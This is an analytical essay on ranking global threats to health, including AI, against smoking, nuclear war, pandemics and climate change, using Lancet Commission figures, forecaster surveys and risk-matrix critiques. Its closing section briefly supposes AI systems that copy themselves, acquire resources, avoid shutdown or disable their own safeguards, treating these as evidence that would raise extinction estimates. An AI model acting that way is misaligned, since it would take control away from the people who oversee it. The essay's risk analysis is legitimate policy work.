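The October 2026 report of the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a major international comparison of threats, tried to measure AI in the same unit as smoking, war and poor schooling, which few official rankings attempt. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the report's AI odds to the tournament, in which superforecasters estimated a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI and AI experts estimated 3%.

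### From hundreds of threats to 17

Natalia Kanem and Christopher Murray chair the Commission. Kanem is a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the University of Washington institute that coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study. When IHME (2022) announced the project, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, it listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance among the threats to examine, but not AI.

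Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports that the commissioners considered hundreds of possible threats, using historical evidence and an IHME analysis of risks in 204 countries and territories. They kept those that posed the greatest danger between 2025 and 2100 and that governments, funders or companies could realistically reduce. The list includes obesity and low education as well as nuclear war because the definition of a threat was, in Kanem's words, "deliberately inclusive".

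The size threshold was a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), roughly twice the toll of COVID-19. Accounts differ on which burden had to exceed it. At the launch, Kanem described the billion as the total burden each threat would cause in the Commission's main forecast. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, describes it as the avoidable part of the burden. A disease that will cause 5 billion DALYs, of which policy could prevent only half a billion, would exceed the threshold by Kanem's description but not by Dockrill's.

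The commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory kill everyone, because they considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100. They also left out mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. That reason is harder to reconcile with including AI, since the Commission's AI threat covers a loss of control to systems far beyond today's. One practical difference is that forecasters had already published numerical estimates of AI risk.

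### What the AI figure measures

The Commission compares threats by their "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100 (World Health Summit, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*). "Amenable" DALYs are those that policy could prevent, which the commissioners calculated as the gap between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one. Their figure of 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI therefore covers only the avoidable burden, and the total could be larger.

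Europa Press gives the figures for six of the threats. Dividing them by 75 years makes them easier to compare with today's harm:

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 308 million |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 215 million |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 184 million |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 139 million |
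| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 125 million |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 25 million |

The AI estimate of 139 million DALYs a year is somewhat below the 162 million lost to smoking in 2023. But the smoking figure is a total of harm that is mostly already happening to identifiable groups of people, whereas the AI figure is an average over many possible futures. In most of those futures the loss is probably far below 139 million a year, and in a few it is enormous.

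CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes AI's burden as about the same as those of natural pandemics and obesity. That does not fit the figure of 23.1 billion for obesity, which Anderson and Dockrill also report. CNN may have used a figure for excess weight alone, since the larger one includes diet and exercise. CNN also warns that data on past illness support the obesity estimate, but no malicious AI event has happened on a global scale.

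Subtracting the harm in the best future from the harm in the worst suits a commission that wants to guide spending, but it can rank a less harmful threat above a more harmful one. Suppose one disease will cause 20 billion DALYs whatever anyone does, while another will cause between 5 and 12 billion depending on policy. The first scores zero and the second scores 7 billion.

The result also depends on how much of each threat's harm the modellers could measure. For climate change, they compared warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and counted direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution. They left out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, so Europa Press says the true burden is probably higher. AI's burden in the table is more than five times that of climate change, but this is poor evidence that AI is the greater danger to health, because it compares an incomplete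 count of fairly well-understood harms with a judgement about unprecedented events.

DALYs have a further limitation for extinction threats, because people who are never born lose no years of healthy life. Dockrill notes that better education lowers the burden partly by slowing population growth, which leaves fewer people to fall ill. Likewise, the generations that an extinction would prevent add nothing to its DALY count. Anyone who gives weight to those generations, as Bostrom's impersonal view does, will think that 10.4 billion understates the harm.

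### How the choice of odds moves AI

Anderson reports both groups' odds of extinction but not how the Commission got from them to 10.4 billion DALYs. A rough calculation shows how much depends on that step. Europa Press gives the avoidable burden of nuclear conflict as 133 million deaths as well as 9.35 billion DALYs, which works out at 70 DALYs per death. If AI killed all 8 billion people alive at the same cost per death, the loss would be 560 billion DALYs. Multiplying that by different probabilities of extinction gives:

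| Source of the probability | Extinction from AI | Expected DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% by 2100 | 2.2 billion |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 16.8 billion |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | Over 56 billion |

The superforecasters' odds would put AI close to climate change, near the bottom of the six. The AI experts' odds would put it second, just above low education. The estimate Anderson quotes from Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would put it far ahead of obesity. Seventy DALYs per death is probably too high for a disaster that kills people of every age, but using 55 would lower all three results by only about a fifth.

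The Commission's 10.4 billion would correspond to a 1.9% chance of extinction, which lies between the two groups' estimates, but this does not show that the Commission averaged them. Disasters that leave survivors would add to the expected loss, and any part of the risk that policy cannot remove would have to be subtracted. CNN quotes the report as finding "wide divergence" among forecasters about AI catastrophe, but people who read only the list see a single figure of 10.4 billion.

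The case for including AI on the list is stronger than the case for its rank. An extinction threat passes a billion expected DALYs once its avoidable probability exceeds about 0.18%, and both groups in the tournament gave AI extinction a higher probability than that. Humanity's long survival implies that the risk of natural extinction is at most 0.11% over 75 years, which would produce only 0.6 billion expected DALYs. Including AI and leaving out asteroids is therefore consistent with the forecasts, provided that most of the AI risk is avoidable.

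The forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the commissioners published four years later. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with Murray, calls the malicious use of AI a "wildcard" and says the Commission wants a yearly review. Such a review would mostly add precision for obesity, but it could move AI several places in the ranking.

### Why two threats form a class apart

The commissioners present their results as a pyramid, with the two extinction threats at the top, the other 15 threats below them and the wider range of health risks at the base. A threat's place in the top class depends on its worst possible outcome, so obesity can be in a lower class than AI even with more than twice the avoidable burden.

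Nuclear conflict ranks at the top because it could cause human extinction, but extinction probably accounts for little of its expected death toll. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, which amounts to about 6 million of the Commission's 133 million expected deaths. Even the experts' estimate of 0.55% amounts to only 44 million. If the true odds are anywhere near these, most of the expected deaths must come from wars and famines that leave billions of people alive. The superforecasters expected a larger share of AI catastrophes than of nuclear ones to end in extinction, so AI's place at the top depends less on an unlikely worst case.

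The "malicious AI" category includes even unintended loss of control to AI systems, as well as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The Commission's list of nuclear dangers, which Common Dreams quotes, includes "AI deployment of nuclear weapons", so a war started by an AI system could belong under either heading. Pathogens engineered without AI seem to have no heading, because the Commission's only entry for pandemics covers naturally occurring ones. In the tournament, superforecasters thought engineered pathogens almost as likely as natural ones to kill a tenth of humanity.

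Dockrill warns against adding up the burdens of the 17 threats, because the same illness can count towards several. According to CNN, the *Lancet*'s editorial describes the goal as prompting action, not ranking threats. That is a fair description of a project built around avoidable harm. But the pyramid still ranks the threats in a way, and readers who see 10.4 billion for AI beside 9.35 billion for nuclear war will naturally conclude that AI is worse. The 11% gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

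### Surveys of leaders and government assessments

Most other well-known rankings rely on questionnaires or official judgement. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods.

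This rise shows that the respondents expect harm from AI to grow, but it provides little information about extinction. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise do more good than harm has no obvious answer on a scale of 1 to 7. Two respondents with the same beliefs may answer differently, one choosing 7 because the worst case is so bad and the other choosing 3 because it is unlikely. Averages of these answers can rank topics by how much they worry people, but nobody can convert them into expected deaths.

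The United Nations' *Global Risk Report 2026* surveyed about 1,300 people on 28 risks. The UN also asks whether international institutions are prepared for each risk, so a risk can get attention in the report because governments are neglecting it. The results are therefore more useful for setting an agenda than for judging which hazard is deadliest.

In both surveys, some concern about AI may be counted under other risks. According to the abstract of a separate Lancet commission, which appears in HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026), the UN and the Forum have ranked misinformation above extreme weather, armed conflict and cyber insecurity as a short-term threat. The abstract also mentions AI's ability to create convincing mimics of real people. A respondent worried about fake videos might therefore score misinformation high and AI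 low, and AI's rank would then understate that person's concern about the technology.

The British government's *National Risk Register* is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials and outside experts describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out the most extreme possibilities, and then rate its likelihood and impact on five-point scales. The 2023 edition treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually weakens society, and does not place it on the main chart. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would presumably count as a cyberattack. AI is therefore missing from the chart because of how officials sort risks, which does not mean they consider it harmless.

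RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) is closer to a direct comparison. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks, and RAND's researchers examined six of them for the government: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They judged that the risks people influence were growing, while those from space and volcanoes were steady. They saw AI largely as a risk that makes other dangers worse, such as pandemics and nuclear war, though they also considered whether it could disempower humanity.

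If AI mainly amplifies other hazards, much of its risk overlaps with theirs, and its rank depends on how analysts attribute disasters with several causes. The RAND team's approach avoids a misleading single number, but a government dividing money between AI safety and vaccines needs more than a statement that both risks are rising.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

The British chart is a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against impact. Companies and governments use these grids widely because they fit on a page and don't require an exact probability for each hazard. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

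The British scales provide an example. One likelihood band runs from 5% to 25%. For deaths, one band runs from 41 to 200 and the next from 201 to 1,000. Consider two invented risks, judged by deaths alone:

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood band | Deaths band | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 190 | 5–25% | 41–200 | 46 |
| B | 6% | 210 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 13 |

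The matrix ranks B above A because they share a likelihood band and B is in a higher band for deaths, but A's expected death toll is more than three times B's. This error arises because each cell covers a wide range of risks. Expected deaths range from about 2 to 50 in A's cell and from about 10 to 250 in B's, so the matrix may misorder two risks, one from each cell, when both fall between about 10 and 50.

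Narrower bands would reduce the error without removing it. Risks with the same expected harm have the same product of probability and severity, and they form a curve when plotted on linear axes. Cell edges are straight, so a finite grid can only approximate that curve with steps. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

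Risk matrices perform worst when the likelier hazards are the milder ones. Cox imagined a two-by-two grid on which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and a set of hazards in which the two values always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is above the dividing line on one scale, so the matrix rates it "medium", although its expected harm is only 0.065. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales is rated "low", but its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much. Among these hazards, every "low" one has a higher expected harm than every "medium" one, so choosing between them at random would work better than using the matrix.

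Among hazards such as smoking, war and AI, the common ones tend to kill a steady number each year, while the rare ones could kill far more at once. The top British band for deaths begins just above 1,000, which is sensible for planning hospital beds in one country but would put a bad flu season and human extinction in the same row. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so it would also hide the difference between a one in 1,000 and a one in a million chance, and much of the dispute over AI is about that difference.

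Planners lose information when they replace an estimate, such as a 6% chance of killing 210 people, with a coloured square in a risk matrix. Defenders of matrices can fairly reply that the charts are meant to start a conversation about preparations, and that false precision has its own dangers. Planners could keep the chart and publish their estimates, with ranges, beside it.

### Rankings by informed panels

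Psychologists and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an alternative, which Florig, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001). Analysts define the hazards and choose attributes that people care about, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible accident, the quality of the evidence and how far those at risk can protect themselves. They summarise each hazard on a short sheet, in the same layout. Participants study the sheets and rank the hazards individually. They then discuss the hazards in small groups, agree on a group ranking and rank them individually again.

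Participants also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the analysts calculate the ranking those weights imply. If it differs from the ranking a participant gave directly, the participant can look for the reason and revise either ranking. Suppose, with invented scores, that one hazard gets 100 for yearly harm and 0 for its worst case, while another gets 10 and 100. Anyone who puts more than about 47% of the weight on the worst case will rank the second hazard higher. Two people who disagree about the order can then see whether they disagree about the facts or the weight.

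The researchers tested the method on 22 dangers to pupils at an imaginary school, ranging from bus crashes to lightning. In an evaluation with 218 risk managers, the direct rankings agreed reasonably well with those implied by the weights. Different groups produced similar rankings, even though their members did not always agree on which attributes mattered most. Agreement was lower for a set of hazards whose characteristics varied more widely, and it would probably be much lower still for a list that included both smoking and AI.

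A panel's ranking also depends on the numbers it receives. Most school hazards have accident statistics, so analysts can fill in the sheets without much dispute. A sheet for AI, however, would need a probability of extinction. If the analysts gave only the superforecasters' 0.4% or only the experts' 3%, they would have made the most important judgement before the discussion began. They could instead ask the panel to rank the hazards twice, once with each figure, and publish both lists.

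## A worked ranking of six hazards, and what a ranking can decide

When two sets of figures disagree, an analyst can rank the hazards under each set and see which positions change. The table below covers six hazards on three measures, with ranges:

| Hazard | Deaths in the latest year | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 6–9 million (modelled) | Effectively zero (extrapolated) | Effectively zero (extrapolated) |
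| Climate change | Up to 0.7 million (modelled) | Up to about 1% (judged) | Up to 0.1% (judged) |
| Natural pandemics | Up to about 0.5 million, COVID-19 only (counted) | 0.7–4% (extrapolated); 0.85–1% (judged) | 0.002–0.01% (judged) |
| Engineered pathogens | None known (counted) | 0.8–3% (judged) | 0.01–1% (judged) |
| Nuclear war | None (counted) | 4–8% (judged) | 0.07–0.55% (judged) |
| AI | A handful to several hundred, or more (counted) | 2–12% (judged) | 0.4–3% (judged) |

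Smoking comes first for deaths, nuclear war or AI for catastrophe, and AI for extinction.

### Where the figures come from

WHO puts tobacco deaths at over 7 million a year. The range in the table assumes that the Global Burden of Disease study's uncertainty about smoking's health burden also applies to deaths. To count as a catastrophe, smoking would have to kill 160 million people a year for five years, more than 20 times its current annual toll.

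The climate figure adds the Lancet Countdown's 546,000 heat deaths a year to a record 154,000 deaths from wildfire smoke in 2024. The sum is an upper limit, since heat and fires would kill people in a stable climate too. *Eșecul politicilor climatice afectează direct sănătatea umană*, a Romanian news report on the Countdown's 2025 edition, gives the smoke figure, along with 2.5 million deaths in 2022 from air pollution caused by fossil fuels. The air pollution deaths count here only if the hazard is defined as burning fossil fuels rather than the resulting warming.

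*The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) reports more than 7 million officially counted COVID-19 deaths. Governments reported 5.4 million of them for 2020 and 2021, so later years average roughly half a million deaths each, and the most recent year's figure is probably lower. Including HIV/AIDS would raise this total, but it would still be far below tobacco's. The AI range depends on whether the count includes deaths in which AI's role is only alleged, and counting deaths from AI-assisted military targeting could raise it further.

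Most of the judged ranges run between the superforecasters' median and the domain experts' median from the 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports the medians for superforecasters and AI experts. For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians from 13 nuclear experts of 8% for catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the biology experts' medians, which are based on only seven people. The tournament also recruited some of its experts because they already studied existential risk. Individuals disagreed far more than the medians suggest. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

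Only natural pandemics have a record long enough to check these judgements against. The 72 large epidemics in nearly 2,450 years imply about 2.2 more in the next 75. Depending on the curve used, between 0.3% and 1.8% of large epidemics would kill over 800 million people, so the chance of at least one such epidemic in that period is 0.7% to 4%. Accounting for modern medicine and the five-year limit would lower this estimate, but some ancient epidemics surely went unrecorded, and including them would raise it. The forecasters' answers of about 1% look reasonable by comparison.

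The weakest entries are those for climate change, because the tournament had no question about a climate catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and their figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural events add up to about 8%. That leaves roughly 1% for everything else, including climate. This method is crude, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes. The experts' separate figures come to almost 24%, more than the 20% they gave for all causes together (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The extinction entry for climate is probably too high, because it is Toby Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

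### Testing the order

The first test uses domain experts instead of superforecasters, and the second assumes rapid AI progress instead of slow. The best source for the second is the institute's 2026 panel, whose median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The panel did not forecast the other hazards one by one, but its answers show roughly how much risk it assigned to them together. In the rapid scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves 5% for hazards other than AI. In the slow scenario AI makes up about 30% of the total, which leaves 4.7%. Dividing these remainders in the proportions that the tournament's two groups gave produces the last two columns:

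| Catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Domain experts, 2022 | Slow AI progress, 2026 | Rapid AI progress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.6–1.2% | 0.7–1.3% |
| Natural pandemics | 1% | 0.85% | 0.3–0.8% | 0.4–0.9% |

AI and nuclear war swap ranks in both tests. If AI progress could only be slow or rapid, AI would rank above nuclear war on the 2026 figures once the chance of rapid progress passed about 15%. The panel's average estimate of that chance in 2025 was 23%, though some members may have misread the question.

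Removing the overlap between AI and engineered pathogens takes more guesswork, because nobody asked the forecasters how much of the overlap they had counted under each heading. Two studies suggest how large it could be. In the institute's epidemic study, AI that matched top virologists accounted for four fifths of the yearly risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would make AI responsible for 85% of that risk.

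As an extreme test, suppose that four fifths of the engineered-pathogen risk depends on AI, and that forecasters counted that share under both AI and engineered pathogens. Listing it separately lowers AI from 2.1% to 1.5% on the superforecasters' figures and from 12% to 9.6% on the experts'. Neither change alters AI's position relative to nuclear war. The risk from pathogens engineered without AI falls to 0.16% and 0.6%, below natural pandemics on both sets of figures.

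AI ranks first for extinction with both groups. The 2026 panel did not forecast extinction, but the tournament's medians imply that between 18% and 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. At those rates, AI's extinction risk is about 0.4% to 0.5% with slow progress and 1.8% to 2.5% with rapid progress. In the tests, AI loses first place only when progress is slow, the experts' proportions are used and the overlap is removed. Pathogens designed with AI then lead at 0.32%, with nuclear war at 0.22% and AI alone down to about 0.18%.

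The order of each pair, with the condition that would reverse it, is as follows:

| Measure | Order | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year | Smoking above the other five | The year has a pandemic like that of 2020–2021, when COVID-19 killed about 7.5 million people a year |
| Latest year | AI above nuclear war and engineered pathogens | Someone uses a nuclear or biological weapon |
| Catastrophe | AI above nuclear war | AI progress is slow, or the 2022 superforecasters are right |
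| Catastrophe | AI and nuclear war above natural pandemics | Epidemics follow the heavier-tailed curve and medicine has done little to help |
| Catastrophe | Engineered pathogens above natural pandemics | The superforecasters are right, or pathogens designed with AI have their own line |
| Extinction | AI above nuclear war | Progress is slow and most engineered-pathogen risk depends on AI |
| Extinction | Nuclear war above engineered pathogens | The biology experts are right and the overlap stays in |

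Some pairs kept their order in every version of the tests. AI and nuclear war each ranked above engineered pathogens for catastrophe and above natural pandemics for extinction, and smoking was last on both measures. Climate change can't be ranked reliably against pathogens or nuclear war, because its ranges are only rough upper limits.

### Smoking and AI on one scale

Expected harm lets us compare smoking, at the top of the first list, with AI, at the top of the third. At 7 million deaths a year, smoking would kill 525 million people over 75 years. Leaving aside disasters that spare most people, AI would match that expected toll if it had about a 6.6% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The AI experts' estimate is 3%, less than half of that.

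AI would match smoking at a much lower probability of extinction if harm is counted in DALYs instead of deaths, because smokers mostly die late in life and extinction would kill children too. Smoking causes 162 million DALYs a year, or about 12 billion over 75 years. If extinction caused 55 DALYs per person, AI would match smoking at a probability of 2.8%, which is just under the experts' estimate and about seven times the superforecasters'.

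### Why the largest risk need not come first

A government with more money to spend needs to know how much harm the next unit of effort would remove. For a given measure, that is

(reduction in yearly probability × deaths if the event happens) ÷ yearly cost.

This formula does not include the size of the whole risk, which matters only because a large risk usually leaves more harm to remove. Hadshar argues that if nothing can be done about AI risk, whether it is high or low makes no difference to spending.

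Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazard A has an expected toll of 4 million deaths a year and hazard B a toll of 400,000. Governments have worked on A for decades, and another $100 million a year would reduce its toll by 0.01%, saving 400 lives. B is neglected, so the first $100 million would reduce its toll by 0.5% and save 2,000. Each further $100 million saves another 400 lives if it goes to A, but only half as many as the previous $100 million if it goes to B:

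| Next $100 million | Lives saved a year, hazard A | Lives saved a year, hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 2,000 |
| Second | 400 | 1,000 |
| Third | 400 | 500 |
| Fourth | 400 | 250 |

A government with $500 million should put $300 million into B and $200 million into A. This would save 4,300 lives a year, compared with 2,000 if it spent everything on A, the larger hazard, or 3,875 if it spent everything on B.

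The result depends as much on the estimated effect of the spending as on the size of the risk. If the government has overstated the effect on B tenfold, the first $100 million spent on B saves only 200 lives, and all the money should go to A. Researchers can measure what a tax or an advertising ban does to cigarette sales, but no one can yet measure how far a safety rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* commented that policymakers also need to know what would happen without a measure. AI companies already work to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean.

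The calculation is easier where AI overlaps with biology. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes an increase in lone-attacker epidemics that amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, and values this harm at about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed half of the increase would be worth up to $50 billion a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave similar medians, though all were very uncertain. Even if the benefit were a hundredth as large, it would justify spending $500 million a year.

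A law against the smaller of two risks can be the better one to pass first, because laws differ in how much people lose by obeying them. Requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders burdens a small industry, whereas limiting the training of new AI models could delay medical research as well as dangerous systems.

### Three views of what should come first

People who agree on every number in the ranking can still disagree about priorities. Ord and Bostrom give great weight to the most extreme outcomes. A society can recover from most disasters and learn from them, but extinction permits neither and prevents all later generations from existing. On the superforecasters' figures, extinction from AI adds about 30 million expected deaths by 2100, compared with 525 million from smoking. To rank AI above smoking, someone who accepts those figures must regard extinction as about 17 times as bad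 as 8 billion separate deaths. Anyone who counts future generations would find that multiple modest, but it is hard to justify if only people now alive count.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward or punishment makes it rational to believe in God. They object that if extinction is almost infinitely bad, preventing it is always everyone's top priority, however weak the evidence. The comparison fits someone who acts on a one-in-a-billion risk better than someone who acts on estimates between 0.4% and 3%, which imply tens or hundreds of millions of expected deaths among people already alive. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority. They disagree with Ord and Bostrom mainly about whether any such figure has a sound basis.

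They instead favor policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, an approach they call resilience. Examples would be better disease surveillance and hospital computers that can withstand attack, since both are useful whether or not AI becomes dangerous. They reject limits on AI development because they expect such limits to increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that people who consider the estimates unreliable cannot be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

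The downside of this approach depends on how much better a specialised measure would be if the danger is real. Suppose a general measure saves 1,000 lives a year however dangerous AI is, while a specialised one saves 50,000 if AI is very dangerous and none otherwise. The specialised measure saves more lives on average once the chance that AI is very dangerous exceeds 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no government can justify that 2% to the people the measure would burden. This reply is strong when a measure restricts people's freedom, but weaker when it only costs a moderate amount of public money.

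Others would deal first with the harms that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for less talk of a future AI doomsday and more action on present risks, a position that *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes but disagrees with. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly pointed to cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It considered fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The same article adds an objection from the global South that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can attract investment and attention while poorer countries bear existing harms, such as the disinformation campaigns seen in Kenya.

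Documented harms have identifiable victims, and a government can check whether its remedy worked. But putting recorded harm first would rank smoking far ahead of AI, and would have given nuclear war no priority in any year since 1945. People who want to start with present harms are usually choosing among the risks of AI, not between AI and other hazards. They also care about injustices that death counts leave out, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans.

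### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

One argument for putting present harms first is that warnings of extinction make people care less about what AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

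Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The extinction headlines raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect, and its estimate was slightly in the other direction. The first experiment found a small rise in ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Together, the results are good evidence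 that a few alarming headlines don't make the public indifferent to present harms.

These results are much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a regulator with ten inspectors cannot send all ten to two places at once. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate should not treat the two concerns as "either-or". That is reasonable for debate, but governments and funders have to divide limited budgets between them.

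The headlines may also have had little effect on concern about present harms because extinction is remote from most people's lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. In their tests, concern about AI rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. On that evidence, someone who wants public support for AI regulation might do better to talk about present harms, even if extinction worries them most.

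### When to redo the ranking

A ranking needs redoing when new evidence bears on one of the "unless" conditions. The most important condition is the speed of AI progress, since it decides the order of AI and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios describe AI in 2030, so it should be clear by then which is closer to the truth. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's next set of questions, including some on climate and on AI's economic effects, will resolve the same year. The climate answers could improve the table only a little unless someone also asks forecasters directly about a climate catastrophe.

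Evidence that AI systems can escape control would matter even more. In the institute's 2023 project, worried and sceptical participants estimated the chance that independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rodriguez and Harris report that the sceptics put this at about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But the two groups began about 25 percentage points apart, and the answer to even the best short-range question was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

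A first major AI accident might change the ranking less than people would expect from the headlines. The 2026 panel already thought an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was more likely than not by 2050, so one such event would be weak evidence for a higher extinction risk. Its cause would be more informative than its size. A software error in a power grid would be little evidence about whether AI systems might act against people, but if a system tried to disable its own safeguards, that would be a reason to revise the extinction column even if nobody died.

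The most useful evidence for ranking nuclear war would be about soot from burning cities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by more than seven for extinction, and suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Better models of the soot could therefore move nuclear war above or below engineered pathogens on the extinction list. The pathogen estimate would be easy to improve by asking more than seven biology experts, and the question should state whether attacks planned with AI count.

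Changes in safeguards are another reason to redo the ranking, because its figures are based on present policies. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If one of them does, forecasters should estimate the risk again with the restriction and compare the new figure with their estimate for the same system without the restriction.
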